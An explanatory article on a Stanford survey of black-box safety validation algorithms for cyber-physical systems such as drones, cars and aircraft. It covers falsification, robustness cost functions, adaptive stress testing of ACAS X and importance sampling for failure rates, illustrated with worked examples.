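# The Stanford survey of black-box safety validation for cyber-physical systems

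## What the survey covers and how it states the problem

Black-box safety validation tests autonomous machines in simulation without requiring knowledge of how they make decisions. For example, a tester runs a self-driving car's software through thousands of simulated drives, varying the weather, sensor noise or pedestrian movements between drives, and records any crash. Engineers apply the approach to cars, aircraft, ships and robots, which the literature groups together as cyber-physical systems, meaning systems in which software and physical equipment interact over time.

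*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) brought safety validation methods together under one set of definitions. Anthony Corso, Robert Moss, Mark Koren and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University wrote it with Ritchie Lee of NASA's Ames Research Center. They posted a first version as a preprint, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, in May 2020, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final one in October 2021. Many of the survey's examples come from aviation, Kochenderfer's field before Stanford. His early work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led to ACAS X, an onboard system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision, according to an interview in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025).

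The survey reviews published algorithms, applications and software tools. It includes no new experiments, so its advice rests on other people's results. Researchers still use its definitions. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) took their description of a black box and their three testing goals from the survey before testing a ship's collision-avoidance system. Kochenderfer, Corso and Moss have also written a textbook on validation with Sydney Katz, *Algorithms for Validation* (2026).

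### Why treat the system as a black box

The main alternative is formal verification, which uses a mathematical model of the system to find a failure if one exists or to prove that none does. Such a proof is a much stronger result than any number of successful test runs, but it has to account for every possible execution, which quickly becomes too much work. Engineers can verify some properties of a small neural network by analysing its weights, but they generally can't do this for a network with millions or billions of weights.

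Corso and colleagues leave out formal verification and call a system a black box if its internal model is unknown or "too complex to explicitly reason about". Under this definition, a system can be a black box even if its owner has all of its code. In a blog post on the survey, the Stanford AI Lab described the choice as trading formal guarantees for scalability. It added that nobody yet has a good answer to how sure one should be that a system is safe when a search finds no failure.

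Even finding a failure in a cyber-physical system is hard, for several reasons. Whether a car hits a pedestrian depends on what both of them do, so the tester has to simulate the pedestrian as well as the car. Failures also unfold over time, and the number of possible sequences of events grows exponentially with the length of the run. Finally, testing often comes late in development, after engineers have removed the common faults, so the remaining ones are rare.

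### The model and the three tasks

The formal set-up has a system, an environment and an adversary. The system is the thing under test. The environment is the simulated world around it. The adversary is the search algorithm, which disturbs the environment in order to make the system fail. A disturbance can be a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading or a pedestrian's step into the road, and the full sequence of them in one run is the disturbance trajectory, x. The simulator turns it into a state trajectory, s, which records what happened at each moment. Since the system and the environment stay fixed, the disturbances alone determine the outcome:

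s = f(x)

The safety property ψ is the set of state trajectories that count as safe. A run fails when its state trajectory, f(x), is not in ψ.

The adversary may choose any disturbances it can produce, however unlikely. Engineers use data or expert judgement to build a separate disturbance model, p(x), which gives the probability density of each disturbance sequence in real operation. Kochenderfer warned in the Stanford HAI interview that a coarse or unrealistic model can lead a tester to grossly underestimate or overestimate a system's safety.

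The following example illustrates the three tasks and is simple enough to solve exactly. A drone flies down a corridor and is hit by 16 independent sideways gusts. Each gust shifts it by a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre, with positive values to the right. The final drift is the sum of the 16 shifts, and the drone fails if the drift exceeds 16 metres.

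**Falsification** is the search for any failure at all:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Such an x is a counterexample. For the drone, one example is a single gust of just over 16 metres and 15 gusts of zero. This proves that the drone can fail, but a gust 16 standard deviations from the mean will never occur in practice, so an engineer could reasonably ignore it.

**Most-likely failure analysis** is the search for the counterexample with the highest probability density:

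maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ

For the drone, the density of a sequence is a constant times exp(−½ Σxᵢ²), so the most likely failure is the one with the smallest sum of squares among all sequences that add up to more than 16. That sequence spreads the drift evenly over sixteen gusts of just over 1 metre, whose squares sum to about 16, giving a density factor of about e⁻⁸. Putting all the drift into one gust gives a sum of squares of about 256 and a factor of about e⁻¹²⁸, which makes it about 10⁵² times less likely. Gusts of 1 metre are ordinary, and the squares also add up to about 16 in an average flight. The failure is unusual only because every gust pushes the same way, and an engineer would learn from it that the drone cannot correct a steady push.

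**Failure probability estimation** asks how often failures happen when the disturbances follow the disturbance model:

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

The term in brackets is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it does not, so its average over all runs is the failure rate. The drone's final drift is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 metres (the square root of 16), so the 16-metre limit is four standard deviations out. The probability of exceeding it is about 3.17 in 100,000, or one flight in roughly 31,600. Neither counterexample gives this probability, because the factor e⁻⁸ only compares the likelihoods of two exact sequences of gusts, while the failure rate adds up the probability of all the sequences that end too far to the right.

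### The four steps, beginning with the safety property

The 2020 preprint went from these definitions straight to the algorithms. In the journal version, Corso and colleagues added a procedure with four steps:

1. Define the safety property.
2. Choose a cost function to guide the search.
3. Choose an algorithm that suits the system, the environment and the task.
4. Run it until it finds a counterexample or has covered the space of possible scenarios well enough.

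The fourth step fits falsification better than most-likely failure analysis, though the survey applies it to both. A tester who stopped at the first counterexample might find only the drone's 16-metre gust and miss the far likelier failure.

For the first step, a tester could write the property in plain English, but a formal language leaves less room for ambiguity and lets a computer score each run. Signal temporal logic is the usual choice for cyber-physical systems. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a number, such as "altitude is at least 1,000 feet". The words *not*, *and* and *or* combine them, and the operators *always* (□), *eventually* (◇) and *until* add time. The survey's main example describes the absence of a near mid-air collision between two aircraft:

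□[0,∞] ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

Here d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. The property requires that the aircraft never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Two aircraft that pass 300 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically satisfy the property.

The survey's other example requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. Because there is a deadline, a single simulation run can show that the vehicle failed. If the vehicle only had to arrive "eventually", no simulation of finite length could show this, because the vehicle might still arrive later.

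### Choosing a cost function

The simplest search picks disturbances at random. For the drone, this would take about 31,600 simulated flights on average to find one failure. A pass-or-fail result can't guide the search, because a flight that drifts 15 metres and one that drifts 1 metre both pass. A cost function instead gives each run a number that falls as the run gets closer to failure, and the search looks for disturbances that lower it.

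For collision avoidance, the number can be the miss distance, the smallest gap between the two vehicles during the run. For a property in temporal logic, Corso and colleagues call robustness the natural choice. Robustness is the margin by which a run satisfies the property, and it is negative when the run violates it. A few rules are enough to compute it.

| Part of the formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
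| quantity ≥ limit | quantity minus limit |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the lowest value of A over the period |
| eventually A | the highest value of A over the period |

Applied to the near mid-air collision formula, the rules give

ρ = the minimum over time of max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100)

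If the aircraft are 300 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically at the closest moment of an encounter, the robustness is 50. If the vertical separation is only 60 feet, the robustness is −40 and the run is a counterexample. The drone's robustness is 16 minus its final drift.

Robustness is still the standard objective function in 2026. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) used it in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* to search for failures of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. One run peaked at 119.6 within that time and scored about 0.4, while another reached 120.2 and scored about −0.2. The first run exceeded 120 shortly after the 20 seconds, but this did not count as a failure.

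But robustness can mislead a search, partly because it is not smooth. A minimum or maximum keeps one value and discards the rest. Suppose the drone had to stay within 16 metres throughout the flight instead of only at the end. Its robustness would be 16 minus its largest drift. If the largest drift came after the ninth gust, small changes to the remaining seven gusts would not change the score, and the search would have no basis for strengthening or weakening them.

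*Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) replaces the minimum with a smooth weighted average. The weights are proportional to exp(−βxᵢ), so low values count for more. When β is zero, this is the ordinary mean, and as β grows, it approaches the true minimum. Every moment of the run has some influence on the score. But the average can never be lower than the minimum, so a failing run may get a positive score, and the tester still has to check the exact value.

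It is doubtful that smoothing helps a black-box tester much. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, a small change in the state trajectory changes the exact robustness score by only a proportionally small amount, so the score has kinks but no jumps. The system itself may well jump, for instance when a controller switches modes, and smoothing the formula does not change that. A tester also cannot follow a gradient back through a simulator whose workings are hidden, which is why Corso and colleagues suggest gradient-based optimisation only where the black-box assumption is relaxed.

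Differences in scale between signals cause more trouble in practice. If two aircraft are 6,000 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, the formula compares margins of 5,500 and 200 and keeps the larger. The score stays at 5,500 even if the search brings both aircraft to the same altitude, which meets one of the two conditions for a collision. Taking a maximum hides changes in the smaller margin, and taking a minimum hides changes in the larger one.

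Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, measured how much a change of units can reduce a search tool's success. They required a simulated car to keep its speed below one limit and its engine below 4,780 revolutions per minute, and ran Breach, a widely used search tool, 30 times on each of five versions of the requirement. Breach found a failure in an average of 11.2 of the 30 trials. When they multiplied the speed and its limit by ten, which changes only the unit, the average fell to 0.4.

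The obvious remedy is to put all signals on the same scale, but Corso and colleagues note that the tester may not know each signal's range in advance. The experiment points to a worse problem. Multiplying the speed by ten put it on roughly the same scale as the engine reading, and Breach then concentrated its search on the engine limit, which the car could not break. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) offers a more careful rescaling, to values between 0 and 1, but a run with a lower score is then only proportionally closer to failure and may be further away in absolute terms.

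Alongside normalisation, the survey lists a solution by Zhang and colleagues that avoids combining the numbers. On each attempt, their algorithm picks one half of the requirement and tries to break it. It favours the half whose robustness has fallen by the larger fraction so far, but sometimes tries the other. Since a fraction has no unit, the choice of unit hardly matters. The algorithm averaged 28 successes in 30 before the unit was changed and 27.6 afterwards.

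Most-likely failure analysis needs a cost that also accounts for probability. Corso and colleagues give two options. The first equals the ordinary cost c(x) if the run is safe and −p(x) if it fails, so that among failures the most likely one has the lowest cost. The second, which they suggest may be easier to optimise, is c(x) − λp(x) for every run, where the tester chooses the weight λ.

On the drone, with robustness as c(x), only the piecewise cost has the most likely failure as its minimum. It still gives the search little guidance, because that failure has a density of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and all failing flights have almost the same cost. The weighted version has no minimum. Sixteen gusts of 100 metres lower the robustness to −1,584, stronger gusts lower it further, and the probability term is far too small to offset this. A tester who prefers the weighted version has to limit the robustness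 term so that drift beyond 16 metres doesn't lower the cost further.

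## Searching for a failure and for the most likely failure

Once the cost function is settled, the tester chooses an algorithm based largely on what the simulator can do. Some simulators take a full disturbance trajectory and return only a score. Others can restart from a chosen state in the middle of a run, or stop after every disturbance and report what has happened. Corso and colleagues sort the algorithms that search for failures into three families, which differ mainly in what they require of the simulator.

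| Family | What the simulator must do | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Return a score for a full disturbance trajectory | Works with almost any simulator | The space to search grows exponentially with the length of the run |
| Path planning | Report its state, and restart from a chosen state or replay a run exactly | Reuses parts of earlier runs and shows which states the tests have reached | Copes badly with randomness, and long runs need very large trees |
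| Reinforcement learning | Move forward one disturbance at a time and usually report its state | Copes with long runs and with randomness | Often needs many simulations, and training can be unstable |

A tester who gets only a final score has to use optimisation. If the simulator also reports its state, optimisation may do worse than the other two, because it ignores everything that happens during the run. Besides the algorithms explained below, Corso and colleagues cover evolutionary algorithms, ant-colony optimisation, multiple shooting and Las Vegas tree search.

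### Optimisation

An optimisation algorithm treats the whole disturbance trajectory as a single point and looks for the point with the lowest cost. For the drone, each point consists of 16 gusts. Even if gusts came in only ten sizes, there would be 10¹⁶ possible flights, and each additional gust would multiply that number by ten.

Simulated annealing is a random walk among these points:

1. Simulate any trajectory x to get its cost, c(x).
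2. Change x at random to get a new trajectory, x′, and simulate that.
3. If x′ is a failure, return it and stop.
4. If x′ has a lower cost than x, move to it. Otherwise, move to it with probability exp(−β(c(x′) − c(x))). Then go back to step 2.

Because the walk sometimes accepts a worse trajectory, it can escape a local minimum, which is a point that scores better than all its neighbours but isn't the best overall. Suppose the drone's current flight has a robustness of 10 and the altered flight has 11. With β = 1, the search accepts the worse flight 37% of the time, and with β = 5 only 0.7% of the time. Testers usually raise β during the search, so that it explores widely at first and accepts fewer worse trajectories later. Corso and colleagues call β a temperature, but it acts as an inverse temperature in their formula.

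A random change can also produce a disturbance that the tester has ruled out, such as a gust above a set limit. "Hit and run" sampling prevents this by picking a random direction, calculating how far the search can go that way without breaking a limit, and choosing a point within that range.

Bayesian optimisation suits simulators so slow that the tester can run them only a few times. It fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untried trajectory, the model gives a predicted cost and an uncertainty. The algorithm uses these to choose the next trajectory, simulates it and updates the model. One rule chooses the trajectory with the lowest plausible cost, for example the prediction minus two standard deviations. If the cost is robustness, and the model predicts 6 ± 1 for one drone flight and 8 ± 5 for another, the rule chooses the second, because its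 robustness could plausibly be as low as −2, while the first flight's is unlikely to be below 4.

Bayesian optimization also works when the same disturbances don't always give the same score. But the Gaussian processes it relies on scale poorly with the number of dimensions and runs. One remedy is to keep a rough model of the whole space and build finer models in promising regions.

### Path planning

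A path planner builds a failing run piece by piece. The usual choice is the rapidly exploring random tree, which comes from robotics, where it finds a route for a robot. In testing, it uses the disturbances to steer the system towards a failure. The tree begins with the system's initial state, and each round adds one more:

1. Pick a random target state.
2. Find the state in the tree that is nearest to the target.
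3. Look for a disturbance that moves the system from there towards the target.
4. Simulate the disturbance and add the resulting state to the tree.

For the drone, a state consists of the number of gusts so far and the current drift. If the target is a drift of 9 metres after eight gusts, and the nearest state in the tree is 6 metres after seven gusts, the algorithm needs a gust of about 3 metres. It can't calculate this for a black box, so it tries several disturbances and keeps the best. Kim and Esposito, in *Adaptive Sample Bias for Rapidly-exploring Random Trees with Applications to Test Generation*, divided the possible inputs into 100 values and tried them all.

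The approach saves work because each new state extends a run that the simulator has already done. If the simulator can't restart from a chosen state, it can replay the disturbances that led there, as long as the same disturbances always lead to the same state.

In testing, disturbances can usually push a system into only some states, whereas a navigating robot's motors can take it almost anywhere. Sideways gusts will never make a drone climb, for instance, so when a tree grows toward random states, much of the search is wasted on ones it cannot reach. To deal with this, Kim, Esposito and Kumar (2005), in *An RRT-Based Algorithm for Testing and Validating Multi-Robot Controllers*, proposed measuring distance in a way that reflects how the system moves, penalising states from which the tree repeatedly failed to grow, and adapting the choice of targets to the tree's growth.

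In the adaptive scheme, the algorithm picks targets around the failure states, with a standard deviation of

σ = (1 − β)(σ_max − σ_min) + σ_min

Here β is the share of recent attempts in which the tree grew towards its target. If steering works, β is high and the search concentrates on the area near failure; otherwise the search spreads out.

The survey's equation 26 defines a successful attempt the wrong way round. It requires the new state to be farther from the target than the state it grew from:

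d(s_new, s_goal) > d(s_near, s_goal)

Corso and colleagues print the same inequality in the journal version, although they then describe growth towards the target. Kim and Esposito, who use the same formula for σ, count an attempt as successful when the new state is closer to the target. An implementation should therefore use "<" instead of ">". Otherwise, the search will narrow when steering fails and widen when it works.

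The basic tree also does not account for how likely the disturbances are. Unless the tester limits the gusts, the algorithm can push the drone past 16 metres with a single gust.

### Adaptive stress testing and its reward

Reinforcement learning treats the search as a series of decisions. At each step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, the simulator moves forward, and the algorithm receives a reward. Over many runs, it learns which choices lead to a high total. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used this approach to look for the most likely failure. Their reward has three parts:

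- log p(x | s) at each step, where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- minus the miss distance if the run ends safely

Likelihood has to be part of the reward because a hostile enough environment can make almost any system fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane too late for any driver to avoid it.

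The logarithm makes differences in likelihood large enough to guide the search. The drone's sixteen small gusts have a density of about 10⁻¹⁰, and its single 16-metre gust has a density of about 10⁻⁶². Both are practically zero compared with a miss distance in metres, but their logarithms are −22.7 and −142.7. Logarithms also turn the product of the densities at each step into a sum, which suits reinforcement learning because it maximises a sum of rewards. In longer runs, raw densities become unusable because they are too small. A typical flight with 600 gusts has a density of about 10⁻³⁷⁰, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero.

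The bonus has to be large enough for an unlikely failure to score higher than an ordinary safe run. If we leave out a constant that all drone flights share, a flight without gusts scores −16, because it misses the limit by 16 metres. The most likely failure scores −8 plus the bonus, so it scores higher even if the bonus is zero. But if the tester measured the miss distance in kilometres, the calm flight would score −0.016, and the bonus would have to exceed about 8. Since every failure gets the same bonus, pushing the drone further past the limit doesn't raise the score.

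The survey's equation 11, which restates this reward as a cost, has a sign error. The search minimizes cost, so each step should add −log p, but the equation has log p, in the journal version too. With that cost, the search would rank the single 16-metre gust, at −142.7, above the sixteen small ones, at −22.7, and would rank even larger gusts higher still. Lee and colleagues use the correct sign.

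*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), which the survey cites for the method, makes a similar mistake. It subtracts a term g from the reward and recommends making g proportional to the log probability. The subtraction is correct in one of the paper's examples, where g is the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a disturbance lies from the average. That distance grows as disturbances become less likely, while the log probability falls. Implementers can check the sign by confirming that a more likely disturbance always raises the reward or lowers the cost.

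### Monte Carlo tree search and the aircraft study

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. They received the software as a compiled program with hidden internal state, so they could not restart it from a chosen state. Instead, they had the search choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. A given seed always produces the same disturbance from the same state, so a list of seeds is enough to replay a run up to any point.

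They searched for good lists of seeds with Monte Carlo tree search. Each round has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the beginning of the run, follow the most promising seeds until the run reaches a point outside the tree.
2. **Expansion.** Add that point to the tree.
3. **Rollout.** Finish the run with random seeds.
4. **Backpropagation.** Use the rewards from the run to update the estimated value of each seed along the path.

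The most promising seed is the one with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

Q is the average reward that followed the seed in earlier runs, N is the number of visits to the current point, and n is the number of times the search has tried the seed there. The second term favours seeds the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. There are far too many seeds to try them all, so the algorithm adds a new one only while a point has fewer than kN^α seeds. The aircraft study used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, so a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.

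Random seeds produce disturbances as often as the disturbance model predicts, so on the drone this search would practically never try a 16-metre gust. But similar seeds don't produce similar disturbances, so the search can't make a gust slightly stronger and can only draw another one.

In the main experiment, two simulated aircraft equipped with ACAS X approached each other. The search influenced the manoeuvres that the pilots made on their own initiative. The probabilities of these manoeuvres came from a model based on US radar data. Pilots followed the first ACAS X instruction to climb or descend after five seconds, and later ones after three. A near mid-air collision counted as a failure.

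Lee and colleagues searched 100 such encounters, with 2,000 rounds for each, and found near collisions in 18. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 rounds each, they found 25. They also compared tree search with random simulation on two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time. Random simulation found no near collisions at any time limit, while tree search found more as the limit increased.

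Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to a near collision, then searched for manoeuvres that would cause one, so the 18% does not estimate how often ACAS X fails. Each search kept its starting position fixed, so at best it found the most likely failure from that position. In the other 82 encounters, a near collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed one.

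The three-aircraft encounters exposed a design problem in ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs by telling one to climb and the other to descend. If one of three aircraft gets conflicting messages, it normally stays level while the others fly around it. In some of the failures, all three got conflicting messages, so they kept to the same climb rate and flew towards each other without separating vertically. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

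Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and looked for encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each. ACAS X alone failed in 28 runs from 10 starting positions. When they reversed the roles, TCAS alone failed in 39 runs from 22 starting positions. The number of starting positions is a better comparison than the 39% difference in runs that they highlight, because several runs from the same start may be nearly identical.

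### Deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the disturbances. If there are only a few possible disturbances, the network can estimate the future reward of each one, and the algorithm picks the one with the highest estimate. If the disturbance is continuous, such as a pedestrian's acceleration, the network outputs the disturbance itself or a distribution to draw it from.

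In one example from Koren and colleagues, a car approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second from 35 metres away. The network controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. If the run ends without a collision, the penalty increases with the distance between the car and the pedestrian, so the network learns early in training to bring them together.

Most such networks need to see the simulator's state after every step, which may not be available in a large simulator. Corso and colleagues describe a version that uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its only inputs are the initial state and its own previous disturbance. In a deterministic simulator, the initial state and the disturbances so far determine the current state, so the network can in principle learn to track it. Since the initial state is an input, a single network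 can also handle different initial states.

### Splitting a large problem

All these searches become harder as a scene gets more crowded. If each vehicle can be in 1,000 states, five vehicles have 10¹⁵ combinations. The survey describes a 2020 driving study in which Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer split the scene into pairs, each made up of the tested car and one other vehicle. With five vehicles, this would leave four pairs with a million combinations each.

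For each pair, they estimated the probability that a given state would lead to a failure. They then combined the estimates with a simple rule, such as the mean or maximum, and used the result to favour disturbances that were both likely and dangerous. A simple rule can miss interactions between vehicles, for instance when the car brakes for one vehicle and another runs into it from behind, so they trained a correction using simulations of the full scene. Corso and colleagues report that this approach found more failures in a complex driving scene, but they give no figures.

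A tester can also separate a car's image recognition from the rest of its software, because there are far too many possible images to search directly. The tester first replaces the recognition network with a version that is always right, then with one that is wrong as often as possible. If a scenario is safe even with the bad version, no recognition error can cause a failure in it. If it is unsafe even with the perfect version, the failure has another cause. The tester then only has to search the remaining scenarios for images that the real network gets wrong. This method requires some knowledge of the system's structure, so it is not strictly black-box.

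### How a search goes wrong

A search can get stuck at a local minimum even after it has found a failure. Suppose the drone also fails if it drifts more than 20 metres to the left. A search that starts with a drift of 3 metres to the left and only accepts improvements will move toward the left limit because it is closer. The most likely failure on that side is about 90 times less likely than the one on the right, but the tester could not learn this from the result.

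Koren and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive stress testing is prone to this problem. It weakens one of their arguments for the method, that the most likely failure sets an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. The bound holds only if the search has found the most likely failure. Restarting from several random points helps, as does combining a broad search with a local one, but neither guarantees that the search will find it.

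Some failures are implausible even when the reward includes likelihood, because the disturbance model may be wrong. In several of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot manoeuvred against an instruction and then obeyed it. In others, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just before they passed. Real pilots rarely do either. They also receive earlier warnings of nearby traffic. The simulator omitted these warnings, so the sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than the model implied. Redesigning ACAS X to prevent such cases could make it worse overall, because it would have to issue more unnecessary alerts.

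A search may also keep finding the same failure. The most likely failure has many close variants that score almost as well, and an engineer learns little from a hundred drone flights in which every gust pushes about 1 metre to the right. The tester can add a term to the cost function that favours unexplored disturbances. Corso and Kochenderfer have also searched for a rule that describes many failures at once, written as a short temporal-logic formula about the disturbances. For the drone, such a rule would be "every gust is more than 1 metre to the right", since any flight that satisfies it ends in failure.

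## Estimating how often the system fails and deciding when to stop testing

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is Monte Carlo simulation, in which the tester draws disturbances from the disturbance model, simulates many runs and counts the failures. For rare failures, the estimate's relative standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures. The drone fails once in 31,600 flights, so the tester would need to simulate about 3.2 million flights.

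### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. The tester draws them from a proposal distribution, q(x), that makes failures common, and corrects for this by counting each failure as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

P̂_fail = (1/N) Σ 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ} p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

If the proposal makes a certain failure 1,000 times as likely, that failure counts as a thousandth. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the disturbance model can. Its variance is

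Var = (1/N) E_q[(1{f(x) ∉ ψ} p(x)/q(x) − P_fail)²]

The survey's equation 13 gets this slightly wrong. It puts q in a denominator where an average over q requires q².

The variance would be zero if every run failed and had a weight of exactly P_fail. The proposal that achieves this is the disturbance model restricted to failures:

q*(x) = p(x) 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} / P_fail

Nobody can build the ideal proposal distribution, because it contains the unknown failure rate, but a tester can try to approximate it. For the drone, raising the mean of every gust from 0 to 1 metre works well, because it centres the proposal on the most likely failure. Half of the flights then fail, and each failure has a weight of e^(8 − drift). A flight that ends at 16 metres counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and one that ends at 20 metres as 0.000006. A standard error of 10% now takes about 450 flights, 7,000 times fewer than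 before.

### Finding a good proposal

With a real system, the tester doesn't know in advance which way to shift the disturbances. The cross-entropy method learns this from the simulations:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, starting with the disturbance model itself.
2. Keep the runs with the lowest cost, usually between 1% and 20% of the batch.
3. Weight these runs by p(x)/q(x) and fit a new proposal to them.
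4. Repeat until the kept runs are all failures, then use the final proposal to estimate the failure rate.

The fit minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. For a normal distribution, this means using the weighted mean and variance of the kept runs.

Suppose the tester keeps the 10% of the drone's flights that drift furthest, fits only the mean gust and uses large batches. In the first round, the kept flights drift more than 5.1 metres, and the mean gust rises to 0.44 metres. In the second round, they drift more than 12.1 metres, and the mean rises to 0.83 metres. In the third round, about a quarter of all flights fail, so the tester can use the real limit, and the mean settles at 1.06 metres.

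Adaptive multilevel splitting needs no formula for the proposal. It splits one rare event into several common ones:

1. Simulate a batch of runs from the disturbance model.
2. Keep the tenth that came closest to failure, and set the first level at the worst of them.
3. Copy the kept runs until the batch is full again.
4. Change each copy in small random steps that respect the disturbance model, rejecting any step that falls back below the level.
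5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the failure limit, then multiply the shares of runs that passed each level.

For the drone, this takes five levels:

| Drift exceeds | Share of flights that pass | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 m | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9.3 m | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 12.4 m | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 14.9 m | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 16 m | 0.317 | 0.0000317 |

Even if the random steps made the copies fully independent, reaching a 10% standard error would take about 3,800 flights per level, or 19,000 in total. That is far more than 450, but the tester doesn't have to guess the shape of the failures. Corso and colleagues report that splitting also handles many dimensions better than the cross-entropy method does.

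The survey describes two further approaches. The first is to train a classifier to separate safe disturbances from unsafe ones, then centre the proposal distribution on the most likely disturbance it classifies as unsafe. This works well if the unsafe region is convex, but the classifier needs examples of failures. For a system that learns, the tester can get these examples from earlier versions, which fail more often and in related ways.

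The other approach chooses each disturbance according to the current state. It draws a disturbance in proportion to its normal probability times the chance of failure from the state it leads to. If the drone has drifted 13 metres with one gust left, only a gust of more than 3 metres will cause a failure, and a fixed shift of 1 metre would rarely produce one. But the tester has to estimate the chance of failure from every state, which is difficult.

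### When the proposal misses some failures

If drifting more than 16 metres to either side now counts as a failure, the true failure rate doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. But if the tester still shifts every gust 1 metre to the right, a flight will fail on the left only about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ attempts. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, because that flight would have a weight of at least 26 billion. In practice, the tester will never see such a flight and will report half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of 10%.

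Corso and colleagues advise testers to look for large weights or a small effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. Neither check would reveal the problem here if applied to the failing flights. All their weights are below 0.00034, and the 225 or so failures are as informative as about 82 equally weighted ones, exactly as when the drone could fail only on the right. A tester who knows that the drone can fail on both sides can easily get the correct rate by shifting half of the flights to the left and half to the right, again with about 450 flights.

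Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, found the same error when they simulated a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright and that can fall either way. The cross-entropy method learned to push it over on only one side. In ten trials of 50,000 runs each, its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only about 5 percentage points, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the problem.

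Their own method trains a neural network to choose each push from the pendulum's current state. The network pushes the pendulum further in whichever direction it is leaning, so a single proposal covers both sides. Its estimates averaged 4% below the reference value, which is within that value's margin of error because the 10 million ordinary runs used to calculate it would have contained only about 200 failures.

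More recent work also tries to keep the cross-entropy method from narrowing too far. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) starts with a proposal that covers the space broadly and limits how much it can shrink, which guarantees a finite variance. The guarantee would not be enough without the broad start, because the drone's one-sided proposal also has a finite variance, but that variance is so large, and comes from such rare flights, that no practical test would reveal it.

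### Learning the whole distribution of failures

A normal distribution has one peak, so it fits badly when a system can fail in several ways. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. The model learns to turn random noise into realistic disturbance trajectories with a requested robustness.

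DiFS first trains its model on ordinary disturbances. It then uses the model to generate trajectories meant to be closer to failure, simulates them to measure their actual robustness, and retrains the model on the more dangerous ones. It repeats these steps with a stricter threshold each time until enough of the trajectories cause failures.

The researchers tested DiFS on five problems with between 2 and 1,200 dimensions. The largest was an F-16 autopilot that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground, with errors in six sensor readings at each of 200 steps. To measure coverage, they collected 1,000 real failures by random simulation and counted how many had a generated failure close by. DiFS covered 98% of them, the cross-entropy method 34% and adaptive stress testing 0.2%. Adaptive stress testing's low coverage is expected because it looks for a single most likely failure. DiFS took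 7.6 hours, compared with 40 minutes for the cross-entropy method.

Random simulation can be very slow when failures are rare. For a simulated moon lander that fails about once in 1.8 million landings, collecting a reference set of failures this way took 2 billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. DiFS covered 88% of these failures with 100,000 runs, while the cross-entropy method found none.

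In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues extended the approach to different starting positions. In their simulation, a car crosses an intersection using faulty readings of another car's position and speed. They trained a separate model for each road the other car could arrive from.

| Other car comes from | Random runs that fail | Diffusion runs that fail | Cross-entropy runs that fail | Diffusion coverage | Cross-entropy coverage |
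|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | no failures |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
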